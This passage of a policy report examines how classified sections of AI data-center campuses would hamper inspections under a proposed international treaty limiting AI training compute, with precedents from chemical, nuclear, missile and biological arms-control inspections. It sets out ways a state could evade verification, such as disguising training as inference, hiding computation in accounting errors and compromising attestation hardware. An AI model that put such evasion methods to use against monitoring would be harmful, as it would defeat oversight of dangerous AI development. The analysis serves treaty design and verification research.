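The government can also refuse a clearance if it judges that the company poses an unacceptable security risk. It could require the company to bar foreign inspectors from the whole campus as a condition of approval, and a developer that wanted the contract might accept. The secrecy of other transaction agreements could hide such a condition, and companies may not even advertise their clearances.

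A company can dispute an unnecessary classification, first with the contracting agency and then, if the agency has not answered after 120 days, before an interagency panel. But neither the company nor an inspector can use this procedure to contest which rooms the government has closed, because it covers only whether information is secret.

Practical considerations also affect the boundary. According to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, most officials who accredit SCIFs want as few separate secure areas as possible because that simplifies construction and monitoring, and unrelated groups sometimes share one secure space. On an AI campus, this preference might help inspectors by keeping all the secret work in one corner, but it might also produce a single large secure area that includes corridors and offices with nothing secret in them.

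The government can end a clearance when the company no longer needs access, or revoke it if the company cannot protect the information. It can also invalidate the clearance temporarily, which stops the company from winning new classified work but lets it continue existing contracts if the contracting agency agrees.

A contractor may still need its closed room after a classified contract ends. Unless the agency objects, the contractor may keep copies of government material for two years, and it must protect them for as long as it has them. A SCIF may also get a new user. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) is meant to let intelligence agencies use rooms that another agency has accredited.

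Temporarily lifting a SCIF's accreditation for an inspection would be difficult. Staff would first have to clear the room of intelligence material. An earlier edition of the accreditation standard, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-2*, allowed the government to re-accredit a SCIF once under the original standards if it had remained under secret-level control and less than a year had passed. Opening the room to foreign inspectors would presumably break that control, so the owner might have to rebuild it to current standards before classified work could resume.

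## What inspectors would need to see and what a closed section hides

US rules allow a company to do classified work in one closed section of a campus while visitors walk through the rest. How much that section would obstruct an inspection depends on what the inspectors need to check and how many chips the section contains.

No government has agreed to inspections of AI data centers, so the only guide is what researchers have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would send inspectors into data centers, and seven would keep a register of where AI chips are. The paper starts from the principle that an agreement must control every group of chips large enough to break it. By that standard, a closed section can undermine an agreement even though everyone knows where it is.

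### The limits inspectors would enforce

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. In November 2025 its researchers published the full text of a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how many operations anyone may use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act also counts operations, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

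| Rule | Operations | What happens above this number |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitored training | 10²² | Inspectors on site must approve the training first |
| Draft agreement, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Banned |
| Draft agreement, new models | 10²⁴ | Banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |

The draft would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft sets a low limit because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computation. The paper concedes that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

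The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips in even a small classified room would usually exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to move such groups into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers.

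### What each check would expose

The proposals combine several checks, because none of them is reliable alone. Some need much more access than others.

| Check | Access inspectors need | What it could reveal about secret work on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Entry to the halls and sight of serial numbers | How much computing power the military has there |
| Chip location | A register, cameras and watched exits | Deliveries, upgrades, and who comes and goes |
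| Power | A meter on the supply to each hall | When the secret work is heaviest |
| Network links | Sight of the cables, and devices that measure traffic | The volume and timing of messages, and their content if unencrypted |
| Records of computation | The operator's logs | The size and dates of secret projects |
| Reruns of sampled work | Code, data and weights | The secrets themselves, if the process leaks |
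| Interviews | Time alone with staff | Whatever the staff let slip |

Inspectors must enter a facility to count its chips, but they don't need to know what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors check a random sample of chips against the register, then install cameras and monitor the exits so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is ready for use today but takes a lot of labor.

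*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets while checking whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. Random choice deters cheating because the operator can't predict where inspectors will look. It doesn't deter cheating in a closed section that the operator knows will never be inspected, and inspectors can't learn what happens there by sampling the other halls, however large the sample.

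The closed section also makes the chip count in the other halls less reliable, since a company could move chips in and out of it between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a similar trick, hiding chips in a declared data center's secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. It suggests stationing inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings. That could work for a classified room too, if the host let them examine equipment entering or leaving.

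Power readings can show that the chips in a closed section are idle, in which case inspectors would have no reason to suspect it. If the chips are busy, a meter gives a rough upper limit on their computation, but it doesn't show whether they are training a model or running one (inference). Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training as inference by slowing the training by perhaps 20 percent, which it could easily tolerate. They suggest that inspectors read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the readings still match. For a classified system, someone the inspectors trust would still have to see the code at least once.

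Network traffic is more informative, because training across several halls sends enormous amounts of data between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic into and out of a data center without storing readable copies. A device records the time of each message and its hash, a short code that does not disclose the content. If inspectors ask later, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. A rival would learn little about secret work from the hashes, but the operator might have to expose that work to prove the match.

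Wasil and colleagues think that to detect forbidden training, inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity. Such logs would support compute accounting, in which inspectors calculate how many operations all the chips could have performed, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Any work done in a closed section stays in the remainder because inspectors cannot examine it.

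Inspectors can confirm an entry in the logs by rerunning part of the work. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. The inspectors pick an interval, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results. They need far less computing power than the developer used, but they have to process its code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to rerun the training in a data center that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. For classified training, the Pentagon would have to put its data on machines that Chinese experts had helped to vet.

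*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) lists building such trusted data centers among the tasks that remain. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

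The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so they would be available first. But a closed section would weaken whistleblowing and interviews in particular. Its staff would have to refuse to answer many of an inspector's questions, whether or not they had anything to hide. An engineer who saw forbidden training there could report it to an inspector general or Congress, but could face prosecution for giving classified details to a foreign inspector.

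### Five thousand chips behind a wall

Suppose a campus has 100,000 chips and inspectors are barred from examining 5 percent of them. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice runs at 40 percent of that rate, so the 5,000 closed chips together perform 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the closed section could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

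That is somewhat more than the EU's threshold and 16 times the draft agreement's limit for new models. The closed section would pass the draft's monitoring threshold in less than an hour and a half, its limit for further training in 14 hours, and its limit for new models in six days, and would reach 10²⁵ in 58 days.

| Closed share of the campus | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (100 chips) | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
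| 1% (1,000 chips) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% (5,000 chips) | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% (10,000 chips) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% (20,000 chips) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Within a month, even the classified room of 1,000 chips in the earlier campus example could exceed the draft's limit for new models. The figures assume chips about as fast as an H100. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so they would take less than half as long.

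A percentage is therefore a poor way to limit closed sections. On a campus with a million chips, even one percent would be 10,000 chips. A limit on the number of chips would work better, and it would have to cover the whole country, because a state could otherwise divide forbidden training among closed sections on several campuses. To ensure that the country's closed chips would take at least a year to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit would have to be 79 chips. For 10²⁵ operations, it would be 792.

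The hidden computation matters more when other developers face tighter limits. Without an agreement, 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would not produce a competitive frontier model, since the best models of 2024 already used about that much. If the draft had limited all other developers to 10²⁴ operations, the same run could give the cheater a considerable lead.

The lead could grow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in less than three years the closed 5 percent could train a model as capable as the whole campus could have trained at the start. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on more efficient training partly for this reason.

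Work in the closed section could also break the draft's rules unintentionally. The Pentagon has discussed training copies of commercial models on classified data, and the draft would ban such training above 10²³ operations. Even a smaller job, above 10²² operations, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and the coalition's staff would get supervised access to the training data. The draft recognizes that some of these data may be classified and proposes logging and other controls to protect them, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to consider those sufficient.

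A state that wanted to cheat could also hide computation among the 95,000 open chips. An error of little more than 5 percent in the accounts for those chips would hide as much computation as the closed section does. Errors of that size are plausible because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a developer reports 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵.

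The state could also put the 5,000 chips in an ordinary building that it doesn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

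A closed section therefore adds few places where a state could train a forbidden model, but it gives a cheating state legal cover. Discovering a secret data center would itself prove a violation, whereas a closed section can openly have chips, power, cooling and expert staff, and the state has an accepted reason to keep inspectors out.

### Separate sites

The simplest remedy is to keep secret work off the campus. Scher and Thiergart recommend that AI data centers not be part of sensitive military facilities, because inspections and chip tracking there would be more likely to leak secrets. They consider this highly feasible within one to two years. The recommendation is a short entry in a long table of possible measures and rests on general reasoning rather than a study of actual sites.

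The draft agreement also asks states to try to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, but does not strictly require this because many data centers already contain both. If ordinary servers share the power supply, inspectors can learn less about the AI chips from a power reading for the whole site. It is also harder to cut the power in an emergency without interrupting unrelated work.

Separation would cost money, because the military could not share a commercial campus's substation, cooling plant and guards. It would also conflict with the Army's plans for mixed sites such as Fort Bliss.

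A more serious objection is that separation moves the hidden chips without making them easier to check. Each of Amazon's government regions might gain about 145,000 chips. At the speeds assumed here, those chips could do the closed section's 90 days of work in about three days. Inspectors would have full access to the commercial campus but would still need some assurance about the government region. Separation helps most when the secret site is too small for serious training.

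It also assumes that commercial and military AI remain distinct. Scher and Thiergart themselves imagine a future in which governments are heavily involved in the largest AI projects. If a government regarded its best model as a strategic weapon, the training campus would itself be the sensitive military facility, with no separate military work to move elsewhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues touch on that possibility when they explain why their draft does not require data centers to be far from cities. They write that other agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities" because of the threat the centers could pose. Their concern there is the danger of AI, not the protection of secrets, and their draft leaves data centers under private ownership. But if an agreement did treat data centers as military facilities, a host could invoke military secrecy for the whole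 campus instead of one room. Inspectors would then depend entirely on the access rights in the treaty.

### Limits on network links

Inspectors could allow secret inference but prevent large-scale training by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. In one common method of training, each group holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The groups then have to combine their proposed changes to the weights, and each set of changes is about as large as the model. In inference, the groups can work independently and need to exchange only text with their users.

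Scher and Thiergart calculated the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, assuming groups of 128 chips, called pods. In training, each pod has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Inference needs only 85 kilobytes a second, so training takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

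A determined state could narrow the gap. Experiments suggest that pods can exchange their changes 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size, which would reduce the bandwidth needed for training to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose limiting each pod to 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which leaves room for inference but makes training about 100 times slower. Loading the model at this speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch, visible to inspectors, that might open a fast connection once every 48 hours.

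By one estimate, the necessary equipment could be ready in less than two years. The method is attractive for secret work because inspectors would not have to read any code. They would only need to check the cables and switches and make sure that the pods had no hidden radio link. Shielding each pod would block radio signals, and rooms for classified computing often already have shielding.

The problem is that the limits have to go inside the closed section. A limit on the single cable that leaves the section would not stop the 5,000 chips inside from training a model together. It would also do little to stop several closed sections from cooperating. The section contains about 39 pods, so a cable with enough capacity for all of them would carry 39 megabits a second. The compressed changes to Llama's weights would cross it in about 28 minutes. The sections would need to send these changes roughly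 every ten minutes, so the limit would make training take less than three times as long.

The limits would have to apply to each pod, and someone would have to check the cables inside the classified room. Even then, these measures would not fully enforce the draft agreement, because a single pod of 128 chips could exceed the agreement's limit for further training of existing models in 23 days and its limit for new models in about seven and a half months.

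Scher and Thiergart also warn that training methods may change. If developers spend most of their computation on inference, using models to generate training material, slow network links will hinder them less. Network limits also don't prevent people from carrying a finished model out on a disk. Security staff already search for classified material at the door, but they work for the host.

### Sealed and counted chips

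If inspectors can't learn what the closed chips are doing, they can at least count them. They could record the serial numbers before the chips enter the room, seal the server cases and then monitor the doors. The count sets an upper limit on the hidden computation, as in the table above, and inspectors could get it without seeing any secret data.

Counting the chips in a closed section is the most mature of the technical remedies. Scher and Thiergart expect that monitoring equipment passing through a data center's gates would take less than two years to set up, and that tamper-evident seals and packaging would take one to five years. A count is enough when the closed section is very small, but if the section held 5,000 chips, a count would only confirm that it could break the agreement.

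The chip count itself may be secret, because it shows how much AI the military can run at the site. Maintenance would cause further disputes, because a security officer may insist on destroying a failed server inside the room in case it still holds secret data. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until the coalition has certified its destruction, and inspectors have to oversee the process. They would need to enter the room, or the host would have to bring them the remains.

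Seals also have to stay intact while inspectors are away. An inspector who can return to examine a seal will probably notice damage, but one who can never reenter the room has to rely on cameras, and the host would not accept a foreign camera pointed at classified machines. The host might agree to bring sealed servers to the door at random times, but this would interrupt military work.

### Hardware that attests to its own work

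The most ambitious remedy would add a small processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor would monitor the chip's work and use a secret digital key to sign a statement that the chip had taken no part in forbidden training. Inspectors could verify the signature without learning what the chip had computed. Researchers call such devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs.

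In principle, this would mean inspectors did not need to enter the closed section. But no version exists today that rival states could trust. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected the work to take two to five years. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could probably circumvent both the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers had solved a long list of problems.

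*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for how much assurance an AI audit provides. The top level, meant to withstand active deception, includes visits at short notice, hardware that attests to its work, and destructive tests of sample chips. The researchers who devised the scale call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Both sides would have reason to distrust the hardware. The Pentagon would be putting a processor partly designed by foreign experts next to chips that handle its secrets. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that experts might overlook a deliberate weakness in the design, and they cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor and that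 the device could lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

China would worry about what happened to the devices after installation. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand at random before delivery. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices during production, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 were compromised, enough for the whole closed section, the chance would be over 99 percent. But these tests cannot detect later tampering, and the host would have years to study the devices in the closed section with no inspector present. A state that only wanted to extract a powerful model from the system might need to compromise only one device.

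Military users would have a further objection if the hardware could also switch off the chips. The draft agreement lists remote deactivation as a possible method. The United States and China would both have to agree before the coalition used it, but a commander would still worry that an enemy might find a way to trigger it during a war.

To allow for secrecy, the draft permits more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. It says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that someone must still verify that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work. It also acknowledges that states might consider the different treatment unfair. The practical difficulty is that the sites relying most on automated checks would be those where inspectors could do least to confirm that the checks work.

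If no method provides enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, but they assess only whether it is technically feasible. A military that depended on the chips would resist. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto the decisions of the coalition's technical body, so either country could block an order to switch off its own closed section.

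## What earlier treaties did when inspectors reached secret sites

Researchers who design inspections for AI borrow much of their method from arms control. Since the 1980s, governments have let foreigners inspect missile factories, chemical plants and uranium enrichment halls that held secrets unrelated to the treaty. In other cases, the host used secrecy to delay inspectors until there was little left to find. The outcome depended mostly on the rules for handling secrets, and much less on whether a site did military work.

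### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers plants that could serve both civilian and military purposes, as an AI agreement would have to do with computing facilities. A plant that makes pesticides, for example, may also be able to make nerve agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely inspects plants that member states have declared. For other suspicious sites, the treaty provides a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand one at any location that another member controls, and the other member must permit it.

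The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or at least 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. If the council does not stop the inspection, it follows a timetable in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the convention.

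| Stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The host learns which site inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| The host proposes a different boundary for the site, if it wants one | 24 hours after they arrive |
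| The host brings inspectors to the boundary | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The host gives access inside the boundary | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return |

The host can't redraw the boundary to leave out a secret room. The boundary the accuser requests must run at least ten meters outside any building, and any alternative the host proposes must contain the whole requested area. The two sides negotiate only how much inspectors may see inside.

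The treaty calls this negotiation managed access. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their residues are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random, or of rooms within a building
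- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places.

A host that uses these measures must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty recognizes a state's right to protect national security but forbids the state to use that right to hide a violation. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access they received, so all members learn if a host gave very little.

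The rules also bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the accused state can refuse the observer, and the final report will then record the refusal. If an AI agreement copied these rules, China could demand an inspection of an American data center, but no Chinese citizen could be on the inspection team.

It is uncertain how well these procedures would work because nobody has used them. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, and there are no known reports of one since. Some practical arrangements were also missing, as 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio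 frequencies inspectors could use.

States have preferred milder steps. In March 2026 France joined a request for clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Under that procedure, the state that receives the request has ten days to answer questions, and no inspectors visit at this stage.

The best evidence on managed access comes from trial inspections. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) lists eight countries that had held them, including Britain, India, Pakistan and the United States. John Walker of the British Foreign Office concluded from the trials at British government sites that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." He added that access should be limited and that the host should prepare the site carefully.

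Hosts gained credibility by being open wherever they had nothing to protect, but inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. Inspectors benefited from following paper trails and looking for anomalies, and the paperwork that domestic regulators already required could help them.

The trials show that a willing host can admit inspectors without giving up its secrets, but one that was hiding something would behave differently. The exercises also used teams of roughly ten people, while the workshop Tucker describes assumed that the OPCW would have to send 30 to a hypothetical 700-acre chemical complex.

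Tucker also suggests that governments have held back from requesting challenge inspections because an accuser has to protect its intelligence sources and may expect an inspection of its own sites in return. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but had not requested an inspection there. Some officials feared that the right to request inspections would lose its deterrent effect if nobody ever used it.

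### The American power to refuse

The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention gave the president a power that the treaty does not contain. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

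This goes much further than managed access. The president does not have to negotiate with the inspectors, offer them other evidence or decide by a deadline. The word "may" also makes the standard easy to meet, since almost any inspection of a site with secrets could pose some threat. A state normally cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty, so a refusal would probably still violate the convention, but the OPCW has no means of forcing entry.

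No president has used the clause against a challenge inspection, because nobody has requested one. The clause also covers the OPCW's routine inspections of American chemical plants, but there are no known reports of a president using it there either. Its main effect so far may be to set an example for other members, any of which could pass a similar law.

Private ownership creates a separate obstacle. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge, who needs probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The government has to give the judge the accuser's evidence, which the accuser may not want to reveal. The convention lets a host country take its constitutional rules on searches into account. A developer that owned a data center could therefore delay an inspection that the president supported,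 even if the developer had never done defense work.

Once the government has authorized an inspection, however, anyone who willfully blocks or delays it breaks the law. The U.S. Code section *Authority to conduct inspections* gives the power to authorize inspections to the US National Authority, the government body responsible for carrying out the convention.

### Nuclear inspections and the security exclusion

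The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites mainly to check that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. The United States is allowed to have such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has no duty to accept inspectors. President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civil sites to inspection anyway. Countries such as Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and his offer helped persuade them to join the treaty.

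After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much of its nuclear program Iraq had hidden, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. The United States signed its own version in 1998, with a national security exclusion, and it took effect in 2009. According to the State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated locations or information.

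Under managed access, a site stays covered by the agreement and inspectors learn something from visiting it, although the host limits what they see. The agency may never hear of a site that a state removes from the agreement through the exclusion. States without nuclear weapons can use managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build a bomb, but they have no general security exclusion.

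The United States alone decides when to use the exclusion, and the IAEA has no right of appeal. Within the government, the department that has the secret decides, following principles agreed for all departments. The Pentagon would therefore decide whether to exclude a Pentagon site.

Congress narrowed the IAEA's access further in 2006. Under the U.S. Code, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance, or let the IAEA inspect it under the protocol. Before the government declares any other site, every U.S. agency with security interests there must examine it. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. The law also bars the IAEA from taking environmental samples unless the president has determined, among other things, that the sampling will not give it access to secrets. The Senate's conditions,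 in a copy on the Federation of American Scientists website, also require security and counterintelligence training at certain sites.

The exclusion can apply even at civilian sites. The State Department's analysis says that the United States will keep some nuclear activities undeclared at sites in its civil nuclear program, and that the IAEA accepts this. The exclusion also covers "locations" associated with a secret activity, which is a broad term. If an AI agreement used the same wording, the Pentagon could argue that a commercial campus with one classified room was such a location and exclude all of it.

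The 2006 law would support that argument less. Its ban on declaring sites covers the two departments' sites, which would not normally include a developer's private campus but might include a data center at Fort Bliss. A separate provision forbids the government from giving the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any facility associated with the departments' activities. That could limit what inspectors learned about a private campus without closing it to them.

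The exclusion does little harm to nuclear inspections because the IAEA isn't trying to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code calls American participation "completely voluntary". But a limit on AI training would bind the United States and China equally. If each could exclude whatever it considered important to national security, each could exempt the training that the agreement was meant to limit.

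Two other nuclear arrangements are better models. The designs of uranium-enrichment centrifuges are secret even at commercial plants, because they would help others make material for bombs. In 1983 the six countries that operated or were developing such centrifuges, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed on how to admit inspectors to the halls where the machines run. Inspectors can normally enter within two hours of asking, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. They look for changes to the pipes that would let the plant make weapons material, and they can recognize those changes without studying the centrifuges.

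The other arrangement concerns fuel for naval reactors. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons remove nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as powering a submarine. The state must tell the agency the amount and composition of the material it has removed, but the agency gets no classified information about how the material is used. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. Australia and Brazil have discussed such arrangements with the agency for their planned submarines.

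The naval rule leaves inspectors in a position similar to that at a closed section where they have counted the chips but cannot see what the chips are used for. Critics of the rule object that knowing the amount of material does not prevent the state from misusing it, and the same objection applies to the chips.

### Soviet inspectors at a missile plant in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Starting in 1988, up to 30 Soviet inspectors could permanently monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Both sides could continue until 2001.

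Hercules also made motors for long-range missiles that the treaty did not ban, including the submarine-launched Trident, so it had secrets to protect from the country whose inspectors were at its gates. Its defense work was the reason for the inspection. The U.S. government was a major customer, which presumably made it easier to secure the company's cooperation.

The inspectors monitored the perimeter and the gates and did not have to enter the production buildings. They could examine outgoing loads big enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages, but a car or a small van could leave without inspection. This allowed them to check compliance with the treaty's limit without learning the composition of the propellant or how it was made.

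Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by X-raying part of each closed canister. In March 1990, Soviet staff sent several missiles out before the two governments had agreed on how to operate the X-ray machine. The governments then settled the procedures, and monitoring continued.

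The inspections at Magna are strong evidence that a private defense plant can accept a rival's inspectors for years, but weaker evidence that a data center could do so in the same way. A missile stage is several meters long and must leave the factory to be useful, whereas a finished AI model can be carried out on a disk, sent over a cable, or used inside the building.

### The biological weapons protocol

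The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits from an international staff and accept investigations of suspected violations. The draft gave hosts considerable control over what visitors could see. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text would not fix it.

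American officials objected in order to protect both commercial and defense secrets. A drug company may have spent years developing a strain of microbe or a method of growing it, and a skilled visitor could learn a lot from the equipment or a single sample. American companies lobbied against intrusive visits. The government also feared that declarations and visits would reveal which threats its biodefense laboratories considered most serious and where the country was vulnerable.

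These worries overlapped at private contractors. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. Battelle, a private research organization, had done some of the work. The government said the projects were defensive and legal, but other states might have disagreed if they had seen them, which gave Washington another reason to dislike declarations.

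Besides their concerns about secrecy, American officials argued that the protocol would not catch states that cheated, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes in ordinary equipment and clean it afterwards. They thought the protocol would expose only honest companies, and they worried that it would weaken export controls on biological equipment.

Supporters, including many of America's European allies, replied that the draft protected secrets through managed access and that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Trial visits in several countries had suggested that companies could protect their commercial information. The Bush administration was also skeptical of other multilateral agreements at the time, so it might have rejected the protocol even if the secrecy problem had been smaller.

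In this case, defense secrecy did the most damage before any inspector had a right to enter. The government never accepted an obligation to allow inspections, so no company had to turn inspectors away. Officials could easily make the same argument about AI, saying that a closed section would let cheats escape detection while inspections exposed trade secrets at every honest developer.

### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

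After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. Iraq accepted these terms after losing the war, so the inspections were not reciprocal, unlike those under the INF Treaty.

An early dispute showed how delay could help the country being inspected. In July 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they expected to find weapons documents. The inspectors waited outside for more than two weeks, then left when the protests around them became too dangerous. Another team entered later that month under a compromise and found no such documents.

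In 1996 the chief inspector, Rolf Ekéus, agreed to special procedures at sites that Iraq called sensitive, such as its security services' premises. A small group of inspectors would enter first, once a senior Iraqi official had arrived. The arrangement resembled managed access, but Iraq decided which sites were sensitive and in practice could still delay the inspectors. At some sites, inspectors waiting outside saw staff remove or destroy material.

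Iraq then claimed that presidential sites were off limits. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight of them, on the condition that diplomats accompany the inspectors. The teams visited all eight within weeks and found little of interest. Staff had clearly emptied the buildings beforehand, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq ended its cooperation later that year. Inspectors returned in 2002 under a resolution that gave presidential sites no special treatment.

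The palaces probably held no banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's security concerns were partly genuine, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government may obstruct inspectors to protect its leader or army rather than to hide a weapon, and the inspectors cannot easily tell which.

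The inspectors had more success at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq presented as a maker of animal feed. They had access to it but couldn't prove its purpose by looking at it. They learned more from import records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. Under pressure, it admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and the inspectors had the plant demolished the following year.

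### Iran's military complex at Parchin

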